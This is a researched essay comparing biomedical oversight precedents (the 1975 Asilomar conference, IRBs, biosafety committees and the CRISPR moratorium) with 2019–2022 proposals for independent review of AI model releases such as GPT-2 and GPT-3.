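# Asilomar, institutional review boards and biosafety committees as models for reviewing AI model releases

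## What was proposed for AI releases, and which precedents were named

In release review, people other than an AI model's builders judge whether the model should be released, to whom and in what form. Between 2019 and 2022, a number of researchers argued that AI needed something like this because each developer was making these decisions alone. Several looked to biomedicine, where committees approve many experiments before they begin, and where biologists agreed in 1975 on safety conditions for a powerful new technique before it had done any known harm. The AI proposals borrowed different parts from different precedents, and the most famous precedents appear in them less often than one might expect.

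### Foundation models, weights and releases

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), written by a large group at Stanford University, introduced the term *foundation model* for any model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many different tasks. A language model is the usual example. Its developer trains it on an enormous quantity of text, having it predict missing or following words and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Nobody has to label the text by hand, which is a large part of why the method scales. The largest version of GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. GPT-3, which followed in 2020, had 175 billion.

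Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge and train it further for their own purposes. The developer cannot take the copy back. The developer can instead keep the weights in-house and let outsiders send text to the model and read its replies through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then monitor what they do and cut off their access.

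*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, a May 2022 paper by Liang, Bommasani and two other Stanford researchers, divides what a developer can release into direct assets, which let people use an existing model, and indirect assets, which help them build a similar one. Weights and API access are direct assets, while papers, training code, data and computing time are indirect ones, so by this definition even publishing a paper is a form of release. Liang and colleagues use the word only for access by outside researchers, not for commercial products. A wider sense, any access for anyone outside the developer, is more useful because the worry over GPT-2 was that anyone might get hold of it.

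Foundation models are hard to assess before release. Bommasani and colleagues concede that it is easier to reason about a specific system for specific users than about a model that people might turn into many unforeseen products. A model can also have abilities that nobody planned. GPT-3 could do a new task from a typed description, although its makers had neither specifically trained it to do so nor anticipated that it could. Flaws in a foundation model pass to everything people build on it.

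### Why GPT-2 and GPT-3 raised the question of who decides

OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full version, saying that people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate abuse and spam. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), by the law professor Rebecca Crootof, recounts the decision and describes GPT-2 writing a coherent nine-paragraph news article from two sentences about unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI released a version with 117 million parameters in February 2019, one with 345 million in May, a larger one in August and the full model in November, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI called its decision to hold back the full model an experiment and, in a passage quoted in *Some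 thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), admitted that it was “not sure that it is the right decision today”.

Reactions split roughly by profession. Many machine learning researchers saw a bid for media attention and a breach of their field's norm of openness, which lets others replicate and check results. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt, even those who doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous. Some other developers did the same. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that Hugging Face chose not to release the large version of a conversational model, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of a similar system, GROVER. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, replicated the full GPT-2 and announced that he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but decided against it after talking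 to OpenAI and others. Nothing obliged him to withhold it, so the staged release depended on his decision.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and gave researchers and developers access through an API, so its control over who used the model no longer had a planned end. Liang and colleagues report that by May 2022, Meta, the BigScience project and the research collective EleutherAI favoured broadly open release, Microsoft offered API access to a restricted set of academics, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models.

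In 2019, Crootof listed who might make these choices: the research team, its institution, an independent board inside or outside that institution, a private or government body, or a domestic or international one. She thought different harms might call for different structures. Liang and colleagues had two objections to leaving the choices to each developer. A single developer that releases something unsafe can harm everyone, and developers that do not share what they learn will each rediscover the same harms, hurting people in the process.

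Concern for openness was also an argument for review institutions. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) suggested that established institutions for publication decisions would make it harder for companies to cite safety when their real motive is commercial. The paper also gave two arguments against restriction. If the motivation to build a technology is strong enough, another group will probably build and release it anyway, and restricting access concentrates power in a few wealthy laboratories. Leahy's replication, done within months and without a large company behind him, is some evidence for the first argument. It is weaker evidence for models the size of GPT-3, which cost far more to reproduce.

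### Three institutions from biomedicine

At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, biologists agreed on safety conditions for experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms.

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Many countries call it a research ethics board or committee. In the United States, a federal regulation, the Common Rule, sets out when a study needs an IRB and what the board may consider.

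An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is a local committee that reviews recombinant DNA work under the NIH Guidelines, safety rules that the US National Institutes of Health first issued in 1976. Among other things, it checks that the laboratory's containment suits the experiment. Containment has four grades, called biosafety levels, matched to the danger of the organism. An IRB exists to protect the people taking part in a study, whereas an IBC protects laboratory staff and the public outside. In that respect, the harms people feared from language models seem closer to those an IBC guards against.

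### What the proposers took from biosafety

The most systematic early borrowing was in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), which covered AI that generates or manipulates audio, video, images and text. Ovadya and Whittlestone broke the safety practices of several fields into components and considered which of them machine learning should copy. Under biosafety they listed written procedures, a laboratory safety officer, training, buildings designed for containment, outside audits, a classification of microorganisms by risk (Ebola is at level 4) and the bodies that set the classification, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They shortlisted training, the risk classification and the bodies that set it for use in AI.

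Ovadya and Whittlestone's list borrows graded safety levels from biosafety but includes no equivalent of the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which approves experiments. The levels reappear among their options for release, where a person or organisation could ask to be recognised as safe, be audited, and then receive all the material at a given level. Grading would start with the recipient, whereas in a laboratory it starts with the organism, though somebody would still have to grade the models.

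Two years later the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, returned to the idea in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which is mainly about papers but defines publication broadly enough to include blog posts and open-source code. Its contributors proposed sorting AI research into risk levels similar to biosafety levels. Factors that might put work in a higher level included techniques that make some activity vastly more scalable, research that enables the impersonation of humans, and applications that could infringe on human rights. The first two would plausibly have applied to GPT-2. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that such sorting is difficult because the AI community has no consensus on what counts as risky. Journals that drew up ethical guidelines for stem cell research could follow an international stem cell society, but AI had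 no equivalent.

The same white paper encouraged the field to explore a counterpart to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. This US body advises on dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause serious harm, and has advised on whether particular life-science papers should be published in full. The Partnership on AI cautioned that the board covers only one country, so AI would need equivalents elsewhere, and that its influence is unclear. The board once recommended removing parts of some research but reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so it is not known whether its original advice would have been followed. The US government set up the board after the 11 September and anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Partnership on AI hoped that the AI field would act without waiting for a comparable event.

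*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), by Sara Jordan, then at Virginia Tech, lists "Institutional Biosafety Committee" among its keywords. It proposes a committee to oversee the ethics of AI research, so it is at most an indirect precedent for reviewing releases. The Partnership on AI cites Jordan's design as an early attempt at risk levels for AI and thanks her as a contributor, so it probably influenced the Partnership's own risk levels.

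### The case for IRBs and the case against

Ovadya and Whittlestone took the idea of a panel from IRBs. They described IRBs as boards that sort proposals case by case into exempt, expedited and full review, apply stated criteria for approval, draw on outside experts and community members, and can suspend or end a study they approved earlier. They shortlisted external expert evaluation and responses that depend on the case. Their ideal system combined IRB-style judgement, applied to biosafety-style grades, with disclosure procedures from computer security.

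They warned that the existence of a practice in another field does not show that people there follow it widely or that it does more good than harm, and they had not tried to find out. In their companion paper, they considered assessing AI projects at the start, as IRBs do for studies of human subjects. They noted that current IRBs have “significant tradeoffs”, and that much AI research develops general capabilities whose uses nobody can specify at the proposal stage.

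By 2021 there were open calls for IRBs for AI, and the Partnership on AI answered them in an appendix. It gave these reasons why IRBs are a poor instrument for limiting the wider consequences of AI research:

- Private money pays for a lot of AI research, so in the United States IRB approval would not apply to it. It is also uncertain how much AI research the current definitions would cover, because there are exemptions for second-hand data, such as the data used to train models, and for quality assurance, which could describe a lot of corporate work.
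- IRBs generally look only at risks to the participants in a study and leave out the consequences for wider society.
- AI research is global and its effects cross borders, while countries differ in their ideas of ethics and in how they run IRBs or their equivalents. There is no single global standard.
- IRBs are complex and resource-intensive, and putting in place the regulation and resources to apply them to AI would be a substantial task.

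Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A board designed for AI could write its own remit and consider harm to society from the outset, which would resolve the point about participants. The point about private money is harder to design around, because it concerns who has to submit to review, and companies were building most of the largest language models. The Partnership on AI thought that IRBs or something similar might become more feasible later, but it put its effort into other measures.

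Stanford had by then tried a way around the IRB's focus on research participants. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began in 2020, is a panel whose process researchers must complete before they receive certain grants. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) starts from the limits of IRBs, which often have no purview over AI research and exist to judge harm to human subjects, whereas complaints about AI usually concern harm to society.

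In 2022, Liang and colleagues published the most concrete of the proposals about foundation models, a post calling for a review board that would consider outside researchers' requests for access to a model and advise the developer. As precedents they named conference peer review, the review of grant proposals, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), and the ethics review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They did not mention Asilomar or IRBs. Their proposal's only connection to IRBs is through the ESR, whose founders had defined it by contrast with the IRB.

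The following month, one of the four authors, Rob Reich, called outright for "some analog to institutional review boards" in Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022). Reich is a political philosopher and was then associate director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). His example was a researcher who scrapes photographs from the web to identify criminal tendencies from faces. He thought an IRB might have refused the project, but AI scientists typically never go before one. He complained that developers could train a model as they pleased, deploy it as they wished and share it openly with bad actors. He offered the norms of medicine only as a starting point and did not believe they could be exported wholesale to AI. He also wanted outside regulation through auditing agencies.

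Late in the same year, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) discussed expanding ethical review for AI and data science research, using mock proposals written as if for a research ethics committee. It too focused on research rather than model releases.

### Asilomar, CRISPR and the record as a whole

Reich's other precedent was the moratorium that biologists adopted on using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to alter human eggs, sperm or embryos. In a Stanford talk reported in The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’*, he called government regulation of AI premature and cited the gene editors as an example of self-policing. The moratorium resembles Asilomar, since in both cases biologists agreed to limit their own work, but Reich does not mention the earlier conference in his published remarks on these two occasions.

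Asilomar appears in the AI policy literature of the period. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) uses Asilomar, nanotechnology and missile defence as historical cases to argue that a research community has more influence on policy when it acts together. The paper is about AI policy in general and proposes no review of releases. A short search found no proposal from 2019 to 2022 that names Asilomar as a model for release review, though that is weak evidence that none exists. The Asilomar AI Principles share the name but are general principles for AI research, development and commercialisation, unveiled in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, after a workshop at the same conference grounds.

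The documents differ as much in what they wanted someone to review as in the precedents they chose:

| Document | What it addresses | Biomedical precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019 | Release of AI research and systems, above all synthetic media | Biosafety practice, including risk grades; IRBs |
| Jordan, 2019 | AI research | IBCs, as a keyword |
| Crootof, 2019 | Publication of AI research | Life sciences in general, with nuclear research and cryptography |
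| Partnership on AI, 2021 | Publication of AI research | The US biosecurity advisory board; biosafety levels; IRBs, as a poor fit |
| Bernstein and colleagues, 2021 | AI research at the grant stage | IRBs, as the thing to improve on |
| Stix and Maas, 2021 | AI policy in general | Asilomar |
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 | Researchers' access to foundation models | None by name; IRBs through the ESR |
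| Stanford HAI (Reich), 2022 | Professional norms for AI research and models | The CRISPR moratorium; IRBs |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022 | AI and data science research | Research ethics committees |

Two of the nine proposals, by Ovadya and Whittlestone and by Liang and colleagues, deal mainly with release, and of these only the first explicitly drew on biomedicine. For the other seven, the comparison has to be extended from research or publication to the release of a finished model. The evidence that the proposers had a particular precedent in mind is strongest for IRBs, although they sometimes mentioned IRBs only to reject them. It is much weaker for IBCs, which appear as a keyword, and for Asilomar, which appears as a historical example about unity.

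## How the Asilomar conference made rules before any harm

The Asilomar conference grew out of an experiment that never took place. In 1971 a student in the laboratory of Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, and another scientist objected. Within five years biologists had paused some of their own work and met to agree on safety conditions, and a US government agency had turned those conditions into rules.

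### From a tumour-virus experiment to a voluntary pause

The student was Janet Mertz. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs her part in the story from letters and interviews. She planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in laboratory animals, to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. *Escherichia coli* bacteria carrying the plasmid would then make enough copies of the viral genes for her to study how they work. When Mertz described the project on a summer course in June 1971, the instructor, Robert Pollack, pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and that a strain with tumour-virus genes might spread among people. He contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop.

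Berg saw no real danger at first. In October 1971 a colleague in his laboratory joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid, making the first DNA molecule built from two unrelated species, but nobody put it into a living cell. That winter Berg consulted the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and suspended the work. Mertz gave up cloning altogether. She told an interviewer in 1977 that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery benefits it.

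In January 1973 Berg gathered virologists at Asilomar for an earlier, smaller meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale said there that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. Berg disagreed and called for a serious effort to define the hazards. He also had his own staff tested for antibodies against SV40. All of them had some, though nobody was ill, so it was plausible that a virus could get from the bench into the people working there.

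The technique then became much easier. In June 1973, at a conference on nucleic acids, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) announced that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids carrying drug-resistance genes and got *E. coli* to copy the result. They used an enzyme that leaves the cut ends of DNA sticky, so pieces from any source will join, as Mertz and a colleague had described the year before. Katja Grace, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, interviewed Berg and others for a case study, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). She recounts that the participants at the 1973 meeting voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the meeting, warned in the letter that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory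 workers and the public, and asked for an expert panel. The Academy put Berg in charge of it.

Berg's panel met in April 1974 and published its own letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in the journal *Science* that July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked scientists only to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

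Eleven people signed the letter calling for a pause, including Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from continuing the experiments. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees with Grace and with Berg's own account that everyone observed the pause. Berg's panel could not check laboratories, so this presumably means that no breach came to light. It probably helped that the pause was short, covered only some experiments and was due for review at a meeting within months.

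### Who came, and what they did not discuss

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg organised it with the biologists David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Singer. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from comparable institutions abroad, and 21 from the press. Session chairs chose some of them. The others were experts on the hazards of recombinant DNA work and scientists who were doing or considering such work. The organisers did not ask governments to send official representatives. The National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, and the National Science Foundation paid for the meeting, including many participants' travel.

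The organisers wanted people to speak frankly about risk, so they promised to keep the tapes of the sessions for the archive and chose not to publish proceedings. They also gave a good part of the programme to the science itself, partly because, Grace reports, they feared that scientists would find a discussion of risks alone boring.

One of the five subjects on the programme was "ethical and legal concerns", but its scope was narrower than that title suggests. One of the four non-scientists at the meeting recalled, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that the non-scientists' job was to tell the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. Grace found that the organisers had explicitly excluded the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique. In *The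 recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), Berg and Singer, two of the organisers, wrote that leaving out the ethics of genetic engineering was "deliberate", partly because time was short and partly because the applications seemed speculative and far off.

### Matching containment to risk

The conference's lasting contribution was a way to let research proceed when nobody could measure its danger. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the summary statement, said that scientists should build containment into the design of every experiment and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

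Physical containment meant cabinets, filters, controlled air pressure and careful laboratory practice. Biological containment meant working with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and with plasmids or viruses that could not move into other organisms. The organisers thought biological barriers would do most to limit the spread of recombinant DNA, since stringent laboratory procedures could make an escape less likely but not impossible. They insisted that scientists test the weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them.

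The statement divides experiments into four grades:

| Grade of risk | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, if the result should be no more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that throws up droplets |
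| Moderate | Most work with DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Work that could produce an organism causing severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weak organisms |

The grades depended largely on where the DNA came from. DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was graded as riskier than DNA from frogs or insects because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The grade could fall once a scientist had isolated and characterised the DNA, or as safer bacteria became available. Safer bacteria could allow some work with animal viruses to move from a moderate-risk to a low-risk laboratory.

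The organisers left a few experiments out of the scheme, saying that nobody should yet clone DNA from highly dangerous germs or DNA containing toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

Almost all of this rested on guesswork, and the organisers said so. They wrote that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less about whether recombinant DNA would help or hinder their survival. They therefore made the precautions stricter at the start, called the grades interim, and recommended annual workshops to reassess them. To find out whether the precautions were necessary, they also asked for research by people who understood bacterial infection, since most molecular biologists did not.

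### From a show of hands to the NIH Guidelines

At the end of the third day the organisers drafted a provisional statement. On the last morning the participants discussed it section by section, proposed changes and voted on the amended text by a show of hands. The organisers reported overwhelming support for resuming most research under safeguards and almost no dissent from the principle of containment. Grace records, however, that three eminent scientists, James Watson, Cohen and Lederberg, voted against the organisers' document. Watson and Cohen had both signed the letter calling for the pause, and Berg had consulted Lederberg before suspending his own work.

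The organisers redrafted the text after the meeting, taking account of the votes and written comments. They left out one section that the participants had not discussed, saying that it suited mainly American institutions. In its place, they attached to their report an outline of how someone might monitor compliance. The participants had therefore voted on the precautions but not on who would check compliance.

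The organisers could only urge individual scientists to use the statement as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes. In the United States that body was the NIH, which had already set up the advisory committee that Berg's panel had asked for. The NIH issued its Guidelines in 1976. According to Grace, it made them a condition of its funding, and others followed them voluntarily. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), borrowing terms from the philosophy of language, describes the scientists at Asilomar as making a promise that bound only themselves, which the NIH then turned into a rule that bound the whole field. Given Grace's account, the claim that the rule bound the whole field is too strong.

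The Guidelines were strict at first and forbade certain experiments, but they were loosened as evidence built up. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. They added that, after millions of experiments, nobody had traced any harm to public health to the technique. Asilomar shows that a field can act on a risk before anyone is harmed, but it cannot show that the precautions would have worked, because the feared harm appears not to have existed. In its summary of Grace's findings, MIRI notes that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. Berg and the geneticist George Church gave Grace a more modest reason for calling the conference a success, that it encouraged better physical safety in laboratories generally.

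### The conditions that made it work, and AI in 2020 to 2022

Grace lists several factors that seemed to matter, including the size of the field, the cooperation of funders and the degree of commercial involvement. Whether the risk could be tested also belongs on that list.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work in 1975, which made it possible, in a way, to keep it under control. Many of them knew each other, and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme they needed. AI was in a somewhat similar position between 2020 and 2022, when perhaps a dozen or two organisations could have trained a model the size of GPT-3. The main obstacle was computing power, which was scarce much as the enzyme had been. But these organisations had no common view of how open a release should be. And once a model's weights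 were public, a very large number of people could use it, whereas bacteria could not be downloaded.

**A shared funder.** The NIH helped pay for the conference, and Singer worked at one of its institutes while she helped write the statement. The agency that would have to adopt the rules was therefore already familiar with them, and its grants gave laboratories a reason to comply. Most large language models of 2020 to 2022 had no such funder, because companies paid for them with their own or their investors' money. AI failed to meet this condition more clearly than the other four.

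Commercial interest in recombinant DNA was small in 1975 only by comparison with what came later. Stanford filed a patent application on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause and three months before the conference, and Yi reports that Berg already knew of the effort. Boyer helped to found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the race to clone the insulin gene that followed, a UCSF team broke the new rules, so commercial pressure began to strain the arrangement almost at once. The pause also had commercial consequences, because Berg's group set cloning aside while Cohen and Boyer went on with other DNA and were named on the patents. AI developers had a larger commercial stake when the question of release came up. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in the year it announced the model, so a rule about releases would have applied to a product it was selling.

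Tests could lower the estimated risk of an experiment. A biologist could measure whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory, and could keep it inside until the result came. If the result was reassuring, the risk grade fell. Developers can do something similar by keeping a language model behind an API, because they can still withdraw it if the result is bad. Language models had no good equivalent of biological containment, though, because anyone who held the weights of a model trained to refuse harmful requests could train it again. The field also had no agreed measure of how dangerous a model was. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was a kind of test, but it could only loosen the precautions, because a bad result after the full weights were out would have come too late to act on.

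A pause without inspectors depends on people noticing a breach. In 1974 only a few university departments did the experiments, and their members talked to each other and needed to publish to get credit for their work. A company training a model in 2021 could keep it secret indefinitely, and outsiders first learned there was something to review when the company published. Pollack, by contrast, had heard about Mertz's plan before she tried it.

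The scientists who raised the alarm in 1975 were doing the research themselves, and Berg later gave this as the main reason the public trusted them. OpenAI was in the same position with GPT-2 but got much less credit for it, perhaps because it had a product and a reputation to build, and because the field's eminent researchers did not join it.

### Who got to define the problem

Critics of Asilomar have mostly objected to how the scientists chose which question to address, rather than to the containment rules. In *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science* for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, the historian of science Hurlbut (2025) argued that the meeting's legacy is a style of self-regulation in which scientists govern themselves and expect public trust in return. He thinks this may win acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has in the end produced distrust.

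*CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha (Issues in Science and Technology), made the fullest version of the argument ten years earlier. It argues that scientists first narrowed the question to the risks they knew best, above all the escape of an organism from a laboratory. Everyone else then had to defer to their expertise, and objections about other matters came to look like ignorance. The article quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The conference did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, and the article interprets the long fight over genetically modified crops, with its wrecked field trials, boycotts and trade disputes, as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had excluded.

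Jasanoff and her co-authors overstate some details. They say that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale did not enter the discussion, but the summary statement warns of serious problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and defers some large-scale experiments. They also mention only a sprinkling of Europeans, although a third of the participants came from outside the United States. It is also hard to show that a broader meeting in 1975 would have prevented the dispute over crops, which had its own causes. Their central point still holds, because the organisers themselves said that they had deliberately left out the ethical questions.

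In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg replied that the other issues were remote while the experiments were imminent. The participants had to ask whether the planned work was dangerous, he wrote, and they expected others to deal with the remaining questions as they became pressing. He denied that the meeting was secretive, noting that more than a tenth of those present were journalists who were free to report the quarrels as well as the conclusions. Leaving out biological weapons has some support from Grace's interview with Baltimore, who told her that, forty years later, natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones.

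Berg also counted it as a success that Congress passed no restrictive law. Jasanoff and her co-authors reject that measure of success, since the public might have wanted a law. More evidence about 1975 would not settle the disagreement, because it is partly about values. It depends on whether one thinks that recombinant DNA needed only sensible laboratory rules or that the public should also have had a say in where the technology went. The narrow approach would be harder to defend for AI, because the feared harms of GPT-2 included fake news and impersonation, on which machine learning researchers have no special authority.

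### The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

The Asilomar AI Principles borrowed the name of the 1975 conference and some of its prestige. The 23 voluntary principles came out of an invitation-only meeting that the Future of Life Institute held in January 2017. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that this meeting repeated the flaw in the original, because a small group of invited experts decided which questions mattered and the public could only read the results. They point out that several leading critics of the industry, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, neither attended the meeting nor signed the principles.

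Blue and Hogan think the 2017 AI meeting was worse in two respects than the 1975 meeting it copied. Wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI organised it, whereas publicly funded scientists had led the 1975 meeting. It also gave much of its attention to superintelligence at the expense of harms that AI was already causing, while the biologists had concentrated on laboratory hazards that they understood.

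Their paper is openly hostile to the institute's philosophy, and readers who take the long-term risks seriously will not accept that attending to them is a distraction. A plainer difference from the 1975 statement is that the principles contained nothing a regulator could have used. The 1975 statement specified which cabinet scientists should use and which experiments they should avoid, so the NIH could build on it. The AI principles called for things like a healthy exchange between researchers and policy-makers, but did not specify which models should be delayed or what tests they should pass first.

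The 1974 pause came before the conference and gave it a deadline. The institute published its principles first and called for a pause only six years later, in a March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but the laboratories did not stop.

### Berg's doubt that it could happen again

Berg defended Asilomar for the rest of his life but did not recommend it as a general method. In 2004 he said it had worked because the public learned of the danger suddenly and from the scientists themselves, the response was quick, and the matter was settled before a permanent opposition could form. Later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, involved economic self-interest and nearly irreconcilable moral and religious views, and he thought a conference on them would be "doomed to acrimony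 and policy stagnation". In a 2008 warning that Blue and Hogan quote, he urged publicly funded scientists to work out regulation with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late".

Many of Asilomar's organisers attended a follow-up meeting in 2000, where, according to Blue and Hogan, participants also agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become polarised and commercial interests undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Imperiale argues that the tools are now so cheap and widespread that a meeting could no longer bring together most of the people who use them.

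The anniversary conference of February 2025 tried to correct the faults of the first. About 300 people from 25 countries attended, including artists, social scientists and people from indigenous organisations, and they discussed subjects the original had avoided, such as biological weapons. The conference produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. Making Science Public points out that an entreaty asks other people to do something and commits its signatories to nothing, so a regulator would have no promise to turn into a rule. The narrowness that critics dislike in the 1975 meeting seems to have been part of what made its result usable. The 2025 conference did not try to agree on anything definite, though a broad meeting perhaps still could.

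### CRISPR as the repeat

Reich's example of scientific self-policing, the moratorium on editing human embryos, follows the Asilomar tradition and involved some of the same people. CRISPR made it much easier to alter DNA at a chosen spot, and changes to eggs, sperm or early embryos pass to later generations. Early in 2015, a group including Berg and Baltimore published an article in *Science* that strongly discouraged any clinical attempt at such editing while scientists and the public discussed it. Eleven years earlier, Berg had doubted that the Asilomar model would work again.

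The group did not ask for a halt to all laboratory research, and it had no power to enforce anything. Critics again objected that scientists were setting the terms. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015), in *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium*, argued that a call from experts could not replace a wider public debate. That December the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit. Its organisers concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until its safety was clear and society broadly agreed to it.

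In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He knew about the international consensus but went ahead anyway. Several other scientists, some in the United States, knew something of his plans and did not make them public. A few days later, Baltimore, the chair of a second summit in Hong Kong, called the episode a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community.

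Peers could impose some penalties. The summit's organisers condemned the work as irresponsible, journals did not publish it, and He lost his standing almost overnight. His university dismissed him in January 2019. The heaviest penalty came from the state. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues and found that the group had forged an ethics review document. The convictions were for breaking Chinese rules on who may practise medicine and on assisted reproduction, not for breaking the moratorium, which had no legal force.

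Reich cited the CRISPR moratorium in 2022, when all this was already known. The moratorium is still a fair example of a profession agreeing quickly on a norm, and the strong reaction to He suggests that most of the profession took the norm seriously. It is a much weaker example of enforcement. The norm failed the first time a determined scientist tested it, and a court then punished him under laws that already existed for other reasons. A developer who published a model's weights in 2022 against every colleague's advice could have expected some of the same disapproval, but could not have been prosecuted for lacking a licence, because publishing weights did not require one.

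## What sets off a review

Most research never goes before a board, because IRBs and IBCs review only projects that meet a legal test. The IRB test concerns people, and the IBC test concerns organisms and what an experimenter does with them. Training a language model on web text usually doesn't meet the IRB test and falls outside the IBC test, so anyone who wanted boards to review model releases needed a new test.

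### The Common Rule's definitions

Under the Common Rule, a project needs IRB review only if it is research and involves human subjects. *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a reference copy of the regulation from the US Department of Health and Human Services, defines both terms. Research is a systematic investigation, including development, testing and evaluation, that is designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. The definition excludes journalism and similar scholarship about particular people, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and intelligence and defence operations.

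A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator collects information or biological samples by interacting with them or intervening in their surroundings. Someone the investigator never meets can also be a subject, if the investigator obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information about them. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was watching or recording, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. Federal agencies must reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, because new ways of matching data can identify people in anonymous records. GPT-4 came out about four years after GPT-2, so a definition written for AI would need to be reconsidered more often.

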